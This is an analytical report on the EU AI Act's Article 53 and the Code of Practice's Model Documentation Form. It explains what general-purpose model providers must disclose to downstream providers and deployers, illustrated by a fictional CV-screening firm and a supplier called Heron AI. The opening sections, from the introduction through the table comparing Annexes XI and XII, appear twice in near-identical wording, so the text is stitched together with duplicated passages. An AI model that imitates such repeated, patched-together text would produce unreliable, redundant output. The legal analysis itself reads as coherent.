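# Information gaps between general-purpose AI model providers and the companies that build on their models

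## The information gap and the AI Act's answer, 2021 to 2024

A general-purpose AI model can do a wide range of tasks and be built into many different systems. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Mistral train these models, and many other companies build products on them. The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, places most of its duties for risky uses on the company that offers the finished product. That company may know little about how its supplier trained, tested or later changed the model. Article 53 of the Act, which requires model developers to share some of this information, is the EU's main attempt to close the gap.

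### Who knows what

The Act gives each company in the chain a role. A model provider develops a general-purpose model and places it on the EU market. A downstream provider builds that model into an AI system and offers the system under its own name. A deployer is a person or body "using an AI system under its authority", except for personal, non-professional activity, according to the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XII*. The person affected by the system may never use it. For example, a firm that builds a CV-screening tool on a bought-in model is a downstream provider, the employer that runs applications through the tool is the deployer, and the job applicant is the person affected.

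Each of them knows facts that the others lack. The model provider knows what data went into training, which design choices its engineers made and where the model failed in internal tests, but usually has only a vague idea of how its customers will use the model. The downstream provider knows the purpose of its own product and whatever instructions, data and filters it has added. The deployer sees the real inputs and how its staff use the outputs. The applicant knows whether the tool got the facts of their career right, but often knows nothing else about the process.

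Testing closes only part of this gap. A test shows how a model behaves on the inputs the tester tried, and quite different training sets can produce the same behaviour on those inputs. A model that recites an article word for word presumably saw it in training, but the tester learns almost nothing when a model fails to recite one. The CV-screening firm cannot find out by querying the model how the developer obtained the training data or whether anyone checked it for bias.

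How the firm buys the model also affects how much it can learn about it, as Engler and Renda (2022) explained in *Reconciling the AI Value Chain with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*. Many developers sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets the client send inputs over the internet and get outputs back, but not look inside the model. The client typically pays by volume and may face a cap on requests, which discourages extensive testing. Engler and Renda also doubted that such a client could do effective red teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave. That doubt is now somewhat dated, since outside researchers do red-team closed models through APIs. They also made a point that has held up better: a company that acquires the "model object", the trained model as a digital file, can probe and retrain it much more freely, but doesn't get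 the dataset used to train it.

### One accountable company per system

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it had a simpler supply chain in mind. Its draft dealt mainly with two parties, the "provider" and the "user" (called the "deployer" in the final Act). The provider was in effect the last company to develop or integrate the system before sale or use. If the system was high-risk because of its use, in recruitment for example, nearly all the duties fell on that company. The draft did not mention general-purpose models. High-risk status depended mostly on a system's intended purpose, and a general-purpose model has no particular purpose, so Engler and Renda concluded that its developer would "usually, perhaps almost always" escape the law. The Commission did urge third-party suppliers to cooperate, in a recital, which is explanatory text without binding force.

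Engler, of the Brookings Institution, and Renda, of the Brussels think tank CEPS, objected that this picture fitted few real businesses. They described seven arrangements. The draft easily handled two of them, a company that builds a system for its own use and a vendor that sells access to a closed, finished product. In others, knowledge of the system was split between companies. A vendor might sell software that trains itself on the client's data, so that the vendor never sees the data and the client never properly sees the code. A developer might sell a general chatbot that an insurance company retrains and uses for a new purpose. They argued that in several of these cases no single company could evaluate the whole system, yet the law would hold one company responsible for it.

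Their remedy started from the idea in the economics of law that responsibility should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party best able to spot and reduce a risk. With general-purpose models, one company may be best at spotting the risk and another at reducing it. They therefore wanted the maker of a high-risk system to get enough information for its conformity assessment, the procedure that shows a system meets the legal requirements before sale or use. They left open whether the market would supply that information or regulators would have to compel it. But they argued that the law should discourage API access for high-risk uses, either by requiring the model provider to keep collaborating or by encouraging transfer of the model object with extensive documentation.

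This argument was based on a typology discussed at two expert workshops, not on a survey of what buyers had asked for and failed to get. The diagnosis still seems right, but the hope that buyers would shift towards model objects fared worse. In June 2024, Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *How the EU's rules on AI models will ripple down* that the most successful AI companies had been closing up their models.

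### How duties for model providers entered the law

By contrast, the first proposal in the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate, was that placing general-purpose AI on the market should trigger none of the Act's requirements. The Slovenian presidency made it in November 2021, in *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). Whoever integrated the AI into a regulated product would count as the provider, but would have no matching right to information from the supplier.

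The French presidency reversed this six months later. Its text of 13 May 2022, the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), would have required suppliers of general-purpose systems to meet many of the high-risk requirements themselves. They would also have had to give "the necessary information" to other providers building high-risk systems, while preserving trade secrets "as appropriate", a duty that resembles the eventual Article 53(1)(b). The draft included a broad exemption from all these duties for suppliers that in good faith excluded high-risk uses in their instructions. Engler and Renda thought even the full set of duties was unlikely to produce documentation specific enough for a high-risk product.

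The Council's common position of December 2022 left the Commission to define the obligations later, in implementing acts, according to Open Future's *The Council adopts common position on the AI Act*. The European Parliament preferred to write them into the law. An April 2023 draft, the *Compromise Proposal on GPAI* (2023), would have required suppliers and makers of high-risk systems to agree in writing on what information the supplier must provide. Article 25 retains this idea. In June the Parliament adopted its position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Act* summary. The position included separate duties for "foundation models", the Parliament's term for models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks.

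Negotiators merged the two approaches very late. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), circulated as a compromise on 28 November 2023, moved the duties from systems to models and contained the first versions of what became Annexes XI and XII. It would have obliged every model provider to evaluate its model by standardised methods and document the results. The *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), dated 6 December, limited this evaluation duty to providers of models "with systemic risk", meaning those with the most advanced capabilities. It presumed that any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations was one of them. The final negotiating round began the same day and ended in agreement on 8 December. Bertuzzi reported that policymakers later admitted they had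 put the model rules together hastily in the closing weeks, and one official spoke of "Easter eggs" hidden in the text.

Under a recital added late to the Act, a company that modifies or fine-tunes a model takes on a model provider's obligations, limited to its modification, so a downstream provider can owe documentation as well as receive it. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, accordingly treats fine-tuners as a separate group between the model's developer and the companies that only integrate it.

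### What Article 53 requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 53* shows no amendment to this article, so the terms agreed in December 2023 still apply.

Article 53(1)(a) requires the model provider to write technical documentation and keep it up to date. The provider must supply it only "upon request" to national authorities or the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model providers.

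Article 53(1)(b) requires model providers to "draw up, keep up-to-date and make available" information to downstream providers who intend to integrate the model into their AI systems. The words "upon request" do not appear in it. On a plain reading, this is a standing duty that begins before integration, while the customer is still deciding. But the article does not require the model provider to send the information, and it sets no channel or deadline. A documentation page open to every prospective customer would seem to satisfy it.

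The information must meet two requirements. It must give companies that build on the model "a good understanding" of what it can and cannot do and allow them to meet their own obligations under the Act, and it must contain "at a minimum" the elements in Annex XII. Because both requirements apply, a model provider that supplies every element in Annex XII has not necessarily done enough. It is hard to say how much more it must supply. The maker of a recruitment tool has far heavier obligations than the maker of a recipe assistant and so needs more information from the model provider, but the model provider wrote one set of documents for both and may not know that either exists.

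### The two annexes side by side

The table compares the minimum information required for the authorities, listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI*, with the minimum required for downstream providers, listed in the European Commission's *Annex XII*. Section 1 of Annex XI applies to all model providers that Article 53(1)(a) covers, and Section 2 only to models with systemic risk.

| Item | Annex XI (authorities) | Annex XII (downstream providers) |
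|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks and types of system the model can go into | Yes | Yes |
| Acceptable use policies | Yes | Yes |
| Release date and methods of distribution | Yes | Yes |
| Architecture and number of parameters | Yes | Yes |
| Type and format of inputs and outputs | Yes | Yes, with maximum size |
| Licence | Yes | Yes |
| Technical means needed for integration | Yes | Yes |
| Interaction with outside hardware or software | No | Yes, where applicable |
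| Versions of relevant software | No | Yes, where applicable |
| Data for training, testing and validation | Type, provenance, curation, number of data points, scope, main characteristics, how obtained and selected, checks for unsuitable sources and bias | Type, provenance, curation |
| Design specifications, training methods, key choices and their rationale | Yes | No |
| Computing power and training time | Yes | No |
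| Energy consumption | Yes | No |
| Evaluation methods and results | Section 2 only | No |
| Adversarial testing, alignment and fine-tuning | Section 2 only, where applicable | No |
| How software components fit together | Section 2 only, where applicable | No |

Annex XII mostly lists what an engineer needs to connect a model to a product. It has no entry for known limitations, although the purpose test depends on them. Its entry on data is also shorter than in the late draft of 6 December 2023, which would have given downstream providers the number of data points, their main characteristics and an account of how the developer obtained and selected them. In the final Act, only the authorities can get those details, which a buyer cannot work out by testing.

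Neither annex lists evaluation results for a model without systemic risk. But Article 53(1)(a) describes the technical documentation as "including its training and testing process and the results of its evaluation". Since this phrase is in the binding text and Annex XI is expressly a minimum, it probably means that any model provider subject to point (a) must document whatever evaluation it has done, in a form that the annex leaves open. This does not imply that the provider must run an evaluation. The phrase can also be read as a leftover from the November draft, which required every provider to evaluate its model.

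The question hardly matters for the CV-screening firm, because documentation under point (a) goes to the authorities. The firm can get evaluation results only through the purpose test in point (b). It could argue that a good understanding of a model's limitations requires seeing how the model performed in tests. The supplier could answer that the drafters listed evaluation results in Annex XI but left them out of every published version of the downstream list. I think the wording supports the firm's reading, although the drafting history supports the supplier's.

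## The information gap and the AI Act's answer, 2021 to 2024

A general-purpose AI model can do a wide range of tasks and be built into many different systems. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Mistral train these models, and many other companies build products on them. The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, places most of its duties for risky uses on the company that offers the finished product. That company may know little about how its supplier trained, tested or later changed the model. Article 53, the EU's main attempt to close this gap, requires model developers to share some of that information.

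### Who knows what

The Act gives each company in the chain a role. A model provider develops a general-purpose model and places it on the EU market. A downstream provider builds that model into an AI system and offers the system under its own name. A deployer, by the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XII*, is a person or body "using an AI system under its authority" for anything beyond personal, non-professional activity. The person affected is at the end of the chain and may never use the system. For example, a firm that builds a CV-screening tool on another company's model is a downstream provider, the employer that screens applications with the tool is the deployer, and the job applicant is the person affected.

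Each of them holds facts that the others lack. The model provider knows what data went into training, what design choices its engineers made and where the model failed in internal tests, but may have only a vague idea of what its customers will do with it. The downstream provider knows its product's purpose and the instructions, data and filters it has added. The deployer sees the real inputs and what its staff do with the outputs. The applicant knows whether the tool got the facts of their career right, but often knows nothing else about the process.

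Testing closes only part of this gap. A test shows how a model behaves on the inputs the tester tried, and very different training sets can produce the same behaviour on those inputs. A model that recites an article word for word presumably saw it in training, but the tester learns almost nothing if the model doesn't recite it. The CV-screening firm cannot find out by querying the model how the developer obtained its data, or whether anyone checked the data for bias.

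*Reconciling the AI Value Chain with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* (Engler and Renda, 2022) explains that how the firm buys the model matters too. Many developers sell access through an application programming interface (API). The client sends inputs over the internet and gets outputs back, but cannot look inside the model. The client typically pays by volume and may face a cap on requests, which discourages extensive testing. Engler and Renda also doubted that such a client could do effective red teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave. That doubt is now somewhat outdated, since outside researchers do red-team closed models through APIs. Another of their points has held up better. A company that acquires the "model object", the trained model as a digital file, can probe and retrain it much more freely, but doesn't necessarily get the data used to train it.

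### One accountable company per system

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 with a simpler supply chain in mind. Its draft had two main roles, a "provider" and a "user" (called a "deployer" in the final Act). The provider was in effect the last company to develop or integrate the system before sale or use, and it bore most of the duties if the system counted as high-risk because of a use such as recruitment. The draft did not mention general-purpose models. Since high-risk status depended largely on a system's intended purpose, and a general-purpose model has no particular purpose, Engler and Renda concluded that its developer would "usually, perhaps almost always" escape the law. The Commission did urge third-party suppliers to cooperate, but only in a recital, which is explanatory text without binding force.

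Engler, of the Brookings Institution, and Renda, of the Brussels think tank CEPS, objected that this picture fitted few real businesses. They described seven arrangements. The draft handled two of them easily: a company that builds a system for its own use, and a vendor that sells access to a closed, finished product. In one harder case, a vendor sells software that trains itself on the client's data, so the vendor never sees the data and the client never properly sees the code. In another, a developer sells a general chatbot to a company that retrains it on insurance information and resells it. They argued that in several of these cases no single company could evaluate the whole system, yet the law might hold one company responsible for it.

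Their remedy started from the idea in the economics of law that responsibility should sit with the "cheapest cost avoider", the party best able to spot and reduce a risk. With general-purpose models, one company may be best at spotting the risk and another at reducing it. They therefore wanted the maker of a high-risk system to receive enough information to carry out its conformity assessment, the procedure that shows a system meets the legal requirements before sale or use. They left open whether the market would supply that information or regulators would have to step in. But they argued that the law should discourage API access for high-risk uses, either by requiring the model provider to keep collaborating or by encouraging transfer of the model object with extensive documentation.

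This argument rested on a typology that CEPS presented to two expert workshops, not on a survey of what buyers had asked for and failed to get. The diagnosis still seems right, but the hope that buyers would shift towards model objects fared worse. In June 2024, *How the EU's rules on AI models will ripple down* (Bertuzzi, 2024) reported that the most successful AI companies had been closing up their models.

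### How duties for model providers entered the law

The first proposal in the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate, came from the Slovenian presidency in November 2021. Under its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), placing general-purpose AI on the market would trigger none of the Act's requirements. Whoever integrated it into a regulated product would count as the provider, but would have no corresponding right to information from the supplier.

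The French presidency reversed this six months later. Its text of 13 May 2022, the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), would have required suppliers of general-purpose systems to meet many of the high-risk requirements themselves. They would also have had to give "the necessary information" to other providers building high-risk systems, while preserving trade secrets "as appropriate", a duty that resembles the eventual Article 53(1)(b). But a broad exemption released suppliers from all of these duties if they excluded high-risk uses in their instructions in good faith. Engler and Renda thought even the full set of duties was not specific enough to make high-risk products built on these models safe.

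The Council's common position of December 2022 left the obligations for general-purpose AI to be defined later by the Commission, in implementing acts, according to Open Future's *The Council adopts common position on the AI Act*. The European Parliament preferred to write them into the law. An April 2023 draft, the *Compromise Proposal on GPAI* (2023), would have required suppliers and makers of high-risk systems to agree in writing on what information the supplier must provide, an idea that survives in Article 25. In June the Parliament adopted its position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* summary. That position included separate duties for "foundation models", its name for models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks.

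Negotiators merged the two approaches very late. A compromise of 28 November 2023, in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), attached the main duties to models and contained early versions of Annexes XI and XII. It would have required every model provider to evaluate its model by standardised methods and document the results. Eight days later, the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023) required such evaluations only for models "with systemic risk", meaning those with the most advanced capabilities. The draft presumed that any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations was one of them. The final negotiating round began on 6 December and ended in agreement on 8 December. Bertuzzi reported that policymakers admitted they had negotiated in a rush, and one official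 spoke of "Easter eggs" hidden in the text.

Under a recital added late to the AI Act, a company that modifies or fine-tunes a model takes on a model provider's obligations, but only for its modification. A downstream provider may therefore have to provide documentation as well as receive it. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) accordingly treats fine-tuners as a separate group, alongside the model's developer, integrators and deployers.

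### What Article 53 requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 53* shows no changes to that article.

Article 53(1)(a) requires model providers to write technical documentation and keep it up to date. They must supply it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them, and to national authorities, but only "upon request".

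Article 53(1)(b), which covers downstream providers, does not include the words "upon request". The model provider must "draw up, keep up-to-date and make available" information to providers of AI systems who intend to integrate the model. The presidency drew the same contrast when it summarised the deal for member states in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). On a plain reading, the duty is ongoing and begins before integration, while the customer is still deciding. But the provider only has to make the information available, not send it. The article sets no channel or deadline, and a documentation page open to every prospective customer would seem to be enough.

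The information must then meet two requirements. It must give companies that build on the model "a good understanding" of what it can and cannot do and allow them to meet their own obligations under the Act, and it must contain "at a minimum" the elements in Annex XII. Because the Act joins these requirements with "and", a model provider that supplies every element in Annex XII has not necessarily done enough. It is hard to say how much more it must supply. The maker of a recruitment tool has far heavier obligations than the maker of a recipe assistant and so needs more information from the model provider, but the provider may have written one set of documents for both.

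### The two annexes side by side

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI* gives the minimum contents of the file for the authorities, and the European Commission's *Annex XII* gives those of the information for downstream providers. Section 2 of Annex XI applies only to models with systemic risk.

| Item | Annex XI (authorities) | Annex XII (downstream providers) |
|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks and types of system the model can go into | Yes | Yes |
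| Acceptable use policies | Yes | Yes |
| Release date and methods of distribution | Yes | Yes |
| Architecture and number of parameters | Yes | Yes |
| Type and format of inputs and outputs | Yes | Yes, with maximum size |
| Licence | Yes | Yes |
| Technical means needed for integration | Yes | Yes |
| Interaction with outside hardware or software | No | Yes, where applicable |
| Versions of relevant software | No | Yes, where applicable |
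| Data for training, testing and validation, where applicable | Type, provenance, curation, number of data points, scope, main characteristics, how obtained and selected, checks for unsuitable sources and bias | Type, provenance, curation |
| Design specifications, training methods, key choices and their rationale | Yes | No |
| Computing power and training time | Yes | No |
| Energy consumption | Yes | No |
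| Evaluation methods and results | Section 2 only | No |
| Adversarial testing, alignment and fine-tuning | Section 2 only, where applicable | No |
| How software components fit together | Section 2 only, where applicable | No |

Annex XII mostly lists what an engineer needs to connect a model to a product. It has no entry for known limitations, although the purpose test depends on them. Its entry on data was longer in the December 2023 draft, which would have given downstream providers the number of data points, their main characteristics and an account of how the developer obtained and selected them. The final Act includes those details, which a buyer cannot work out by testing, only in the authorities' list.

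Neither annex lists evaluation results for a model without systemic risk, but Article 53(1)(a) describes the technical documentation as "including its training and testing process and the results of its evaluation". This probably means that any model provider subject to point (a) must document whatever evaluation it has done, since the phrase is in the binding text and Annex XI, which leaves the form of that documentation open, is expressly a minimum. It does not follow that the provider must run an evaluation. The phrase can also be read as a leftover from the November draft, in which every provider had to evaluate its model.

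For the CV-screening firm the question hardly matters, since documentation under point (a) goes to the authorities. The firm's only route to evaluation results within Article 53 is the purpose test in point (b). The wording favours the firm, which could argue that a good understanding of a model's limitations requires seeing how it performed in tests. The supplier could answer with the drafting history, which favours its side because the drafters listed evaluation results in Annex XI but left them out of the downstream list in both late drafts and in the final Act.

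### Trade secrets, open models and companies outside the Code

The supplier has a further defence, because both tests in point (b) apply "without prejudice to" the protection of intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets. Point (a) has no such reservation. Authorities may receive secrets, which Article 53(7) requires them to keep confidential, but a downstream provider may be refused them. Article 53 does not specify who decides whether a claim of secrecy is justified, or whether a supplier must offer the information under a non-disclosure agreement before withholding it. A supplier that used this defence to omit an entire Annex XII item would be stretching the reservation, since the drafters had already chosen a short list, but the wording does not rule it out.

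Open-source models are exempt from points (a) and (b). To qualify, a provider must release the model under a free and open-source licence that allows access, use, modification and distribution. It must also publish the parameters, including the weights (the numbers that training produces), and information on architecture and usage. Models with systemic risk are not exempt, and exempt providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Engler and Renda had argued for exempting open-source releases, partly because anyone can examine such a model. They also called documentation of the training data "very valuable" to later developers, but the exemption removes the duty to provide it. A firm that builds on an exempt model can test it freely but may have only the public summary as a source of information about the training data.

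Until a harmonised European standard exists, model providers can rely on a code of practice to show that they comply. The Code of July 2025, with its Model Documentation Form, serves this purpose. A provider that does not adhere to the Code owes its customers the same information, but must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. In the December 2023 draft, this requirement applied only to providers of models with systemic risk, and the Commission had to approve the alternative means. The final rule applies to every model provider but requires assessment instead of approval, and Article 53 does not define "adequate".

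### What a deployer receives

Model providers must give the information in Article 53(1)(b) to providers of AI systems. The employer that uses the CV-screening tool is a deployer. Unless it also builds AI systems, it has no right to the information under that provision, even if it depends heavily on the model.

Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system, rather than the model provider, to inform deployers. The system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and it must come with instructions for use containing "concise, complete, correct and clear information", in the wording of RGPD's *Article 13*. These duties begin to apply on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*. They concern the finished tool, so the employer should learn what the tool is for and how to read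 its scores, but need not receive the model provider's documentation. Article 13 gives nothing to deployers of systems that are not high-risk. Even for a high-risk system, the downstream provider writes the instructions and cannot pass on facts about the model that its own supplier never gave it.

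## The Code of Practice and its Model Documentation Form, 2024 to 2025

The Code of Practice settles much of what Article 53 leaves open about how quickly and in what detail model providers must inform their customers. It applies to Signatories, the model providers that choose to sign it. Signing is not conclusive evidence that a provider complies with the Act. The Code's Transparency chapter consists of one commitment, three measures and a template called the Model Documentation Form.

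### Who wrote the chapter

The AI Office organised the drafting and appointed independent experts to lead it. Nuria Oliver co-chaired the working group on transparency and copyright, and Rishi Bommasani was one of its vice-chairs. Both are named on the final chapter.

Nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening plenary on 30 September 2024, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They included downstream providers, who could comment at working group meetings or in writing. Model providers, as the Code's "main addressees", also had their own workshops with the chairs. The first took place in October 2024, and the AI Office scheduled a fourth round for late March 2025. The chairs were still planning a workshop for downstream industry when the third draft came out that month, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI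 Code of Practice published* (2025). Model providers had better access, but that alone does not prove that they got particular items removed.

The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the Code. The final text appeared on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties in Article 53 began to apply.

### What the drafts offered downstream providers

Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, the chairs and vice-chairs of the four working groups, presented the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* in November 2024. They received 354 responses and published the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on 19 December 2024. Both drafts contained a table with one column for the authorities and another for downstream providers. The table below compares what downstream providers would have received under the drafts with what they get under the final chapter by Oliver and Bommasani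 in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*.

| Item | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Total and active | Total and active | A range for the total |
| Sources of data | Acquisition methods and the fraction from each source | Acquisition methods and collection periods | Tick-boxes for broad categories |
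| Content of data | Main characteristics | General description | Type only, such as text or images |
| Data processing | Details, such as any filtering of harmful or private data | General description | General description |
| High-risk uses | Any that the model can serve | List of any that the model can serve | No separate entry |
| Evidence that the model is authentic | Yes | Yes | No |
| Other models that it builds on | No | No | Names and versions |
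| Test results | No | No | No |
| Further information | General statement in an appendix | No | On request, normally within 14 days |

The fixed list became less informative, especially about data. It also lost the entry on high-risk uses, which matters to the CV-screening firm. The second draft would have required a supplier to list the types of high-risk system its model could be integrated into, so the firm could have checked whether recruitment was among them.

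*Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, by Oliver and Bommasani (March 2025), introduced the Form, the public contact point, the rule on keeping old documents and a duty to give downstream providers whatever additional information they needed. Signatories would have had to provide this information "in a timely manner", even without a request. The final text sets a firmer deadline but requires downstream providers to request the information.

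Two smaller changes disadvantaged customers. Under the third draft, providers would keep old documents for ten years after the model's withdrawal, whereas the final text counts the ten years from its release. The third draft also included a copy of, or link to, the documentation of any model on which the new one was built, where accessible. The final Form includes only the names and versions of those models.

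Under the first two drafts of the Code, model providers would have given test results to the authorities but not to the companies building on their models. The first draft covered the testing process and its results, with a statement if the provider had done no testing, and the second covered "all tests and test results". Both cited Article 53(1)(a) as the basis, which suggests that the chairs then read it as covering every model provider's evaluations. In the third draft, the fields for evaluation and adversarial testing applied only to models with systemic risk. The final Form has no such fields. For models with systemic risk, the chapter refers to Measure 10.1 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter.

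### The three measures

Measure 1.1 requires a Signatory to have documentation ready when it places a model on the market. The documentation must contain at least all the information in the Form, but the layout can differ. The Signatory must update the documentation when relevant facts change, including when it updates the model, and keep earlier versions until ten years after the model went on the market.

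An update probably does not restart the ten-year retention period. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (18 July 2025) treat all later development by the original provider as part of the same model's lifecycle. If a Signatory replaced a document in the ninth year, it would need to keep the old version for only one more year. Measure 1.1 also does not require the Signatory to alert customers to a change.

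Under Measure 1.2, Signatories must publish contact details, normally on their websites, so that the AI Office and downstream providers can request information. They must give the AI Office the information it requests by the deadline stated in the request. National authorities must go through the AI Office, which requests information on their behalf if they need it for their supervisory work.

Downstream providers are entitled to the latest version of every item in their column. According to a note at the top of the *Model Documentation Form*, Signatories should make this information available "proactively", and the European Commission's *General FAQ* repeats the point. A Signatory that publishes only an email address and waits for questions would therefore have a weak case that it complies.

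The customer can also request information beyond the Form. The Signatory must supply it insofar as the customer needs it to understand the capabilities and limitations relevant to its own system and to comply with the AI Act. The Signatory must do so within a reasonable time and no later than 14 days after the request, "save for exceptional circumstances". This is the most valuable part of the chapter for the customer, because it can get information specific to its product. A recruitment firm, for example, could ask about bias in ranking candidates.

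However, what a customer learns under this right depends on what it asks, and the Signatory may still refuse in order to protect trade secrets or other confidential information. The chapter does not define exceptional circumstances or set out a procedure for settling disagreements. A firm whose product runs on an older version of the model would also have to request the old documents, since the standing duty covers only the latest ones.

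Measure 1.3 requires Signatories to control the quality and integrity of the documents, retain them as evidence of compliance and protect them from unintended alteration. It encourages Signatories to follow established technical standards but does not require an outside check that the entries are true.

### The Form, column by column

The official Word version of the Form has 45 labelled rows with checkboxes for the AI Office, national authorities and downstream providers, plus one row of crosses without a label. Downstream providers get 23 of the labelled items, and the other 22 go only to authorities.

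The second figure somewhat exaggerates the difference. Three subjects take up two of those rows each, because the AI Office gets a more precise answer than national authorities do. For another three (model size, distribution channels and licence), downstream providers get their own version of the item. That leaves 16 subjects on which the downstream column has nothing:

- Evidence of the model's authenticity and the rationale for its design.
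- The training process and the reasons for key choices in it.
- How the provider obtained and selected the data, how many data points it used, and the data's scope and main characteristics.
- Measures to detect unsuitable data sources and identifiable biases.
- Training time, the amount of computation used for training, and the method of measuring that computation.
- Energy used for training, computation used to run the model, and the method of measuring each.

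The entries on data scope and bias measures are directly relevant to a recruitment firm's product, though the energy figures would be of little use to it. A Signatory will already have written these entries for the authorities. Since the blank Form is public, the firm can use the authorities' columns as a checklist for its requests under Measure 1.2.

The downstream column is also short. The Form recommends a length for most written answers. These lengths total about 1,120 words for answers that go to downstream providers, including 300 on data curation, and about 1,900 words for answers that go only to authorities.

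The Form may even fall below the legal minimum on model size. Annex XII lists the "number of parameters", but downstream providers get only one of eight ranges, such as 100 billion to 500 billion. The AI Office gets the number to at least two significant figures. Downstream providers may only need to know roughly how large the model is, but a range is a strained reading of "number".

No column has a field for evaluation results or known limitations. A careful provider might mention a weakness when describing systems its model should not be built into, but providers can choose to describe only suitable systems.

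### A completed downstream column

In this example, a fictional company, Heron AI, sells API access to a model called Heron-2, and the CV-screening firm is considering it. The table covers all 23 downstream items, with related ones grouped.

| Form items | Heron AI's entry |
|---|---|
| Provider and model name | Heron AI GmbH; Heron-2, versions 2.0 and 2.1 |
| First release and EU release | 3 March 2026; 10 March 2026 |
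| Models it builds on | N/A |
| Architecture and size | Transformer; 100 billion to 500 billion parameters |
| Inputs and maximum size | Text, 200,000 tokens (word fragments); images, 20 megabytes |
| Outputs and maximum size | Text, 16,000 tokens |
| Distribution, licence and additional assets | Paid API; proprietary terms of service; no additional assets |
| Acceptable use policy | Link to Heron AI's website |
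| Intended uses | Drafting, summarising, translation, data analysis |
| Suitable systems | Conversational assistants and decision support systems |
| Means of integration, hardware and software | API instructions; hardware N/A; client library, version 4 |
| Data types | Text and images |
| Data provenance | Ticks for web crawling, public datasets, private third-party datasets and synthetic data |
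| Data curation | Removal of duplicates, advertisements and badly formatted pages; conversion of text into tokens |

Heron AI has now completed every downstream field. The firm knows how to connect the model and that it can accept a long CV. "Decision support systems" might include recruitment, though the firm would need to check that Heron AI's acceptable use policy does not prohibit it.

Some of the information the firm still lacks is in the form's columns for the authorities. The firm cannot tell which languages and countries the training data covers, whether Heron AI looked for bias in it, or what the final stages of training rewarded. If most of the text about careers came from the United States, for example, the model might misread a German vocational qualification. The firm may learn more about the data from the separate public summary of training content, but not about the design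 choices.

Other information the firm lacks is not in the Form at all, including how often Heron-2 invents a qualification, whether its rankings change when only the candidate's name does, which failures Heron AI found before release, and how version 2.1 behaves differently from 2.0. The firm can test some of this itself and request Heron AI's results under Measure 1.2. But Heron AI may never have tested the model on recruitment, and the measure does not clearly require it to run new tests for a customer.

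### When a customer becomes a model provider

If the firm trains Heron-2 further on old applications, it may become a model provider itself. The Act does not specify how large a modification must be to make a company a provider. Under the July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The main indicator is computation, and the company probably qualifies as a provider if its modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

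Few customers will come close to the threshold. Training takes about six floating-point operations per parameter per token, by a common approximation, so fine-tuning a model of 100 billion parameters on 50 million tokens of CVs would take about 3 × 10^19 operations. If training the original model took 10^24 operations, the threshold would be about 3.3 × 10^23, roughly 11,000 times as much as the fine-tuning. The European Commission acknowledged that few modifications currently meet its criterion and described it as "primarily forward-looking".

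To apply the threshold, the customer needs to know how much computation the original model took to train, but the Form lists that figure for authorities only. The customer could estimate it from the number of parameters and the amount of training data, but the downstream column has only a range for the number of parameters and nothing for the amount of data. If the customer cannot know or estimate the figure, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10^25 operations when the original is a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models.

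The fallback can put a poorly informed customer at a disadvantage. Suppose a model without systemic risk was trained using 9 × 10^24 operations. A customer that knows this can use up to 3 × 10^24 before crossing the threshold, while one that doesn't would cross it at about 3.3 × 10^22, some 90 times less. A customer could therefore become a model provider because its supplier didn't disclose the figure. In practice this would affect only customers doing very heavy training, who are also best placed to insist on an answer.

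A customer that crosses the threshold needs to document only its modification, including any new training data, for the authorities and downstream providers. Its copyright policy and public summary of training content need to cover only the data used in the modification. A customer based outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU. If the original model has systemic risk, the modified model counts as having systemic risk too, so the customer must also notify the Commission and meet the additional obligations for such models, including risk assessment.

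It is not always clear who has modified a model. For example, a customer may upload data through an API while the original developer runs the training and keeps the resulting weights. The guidelines say that such cases should be assessed individually and that control over the weights may be important. They are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

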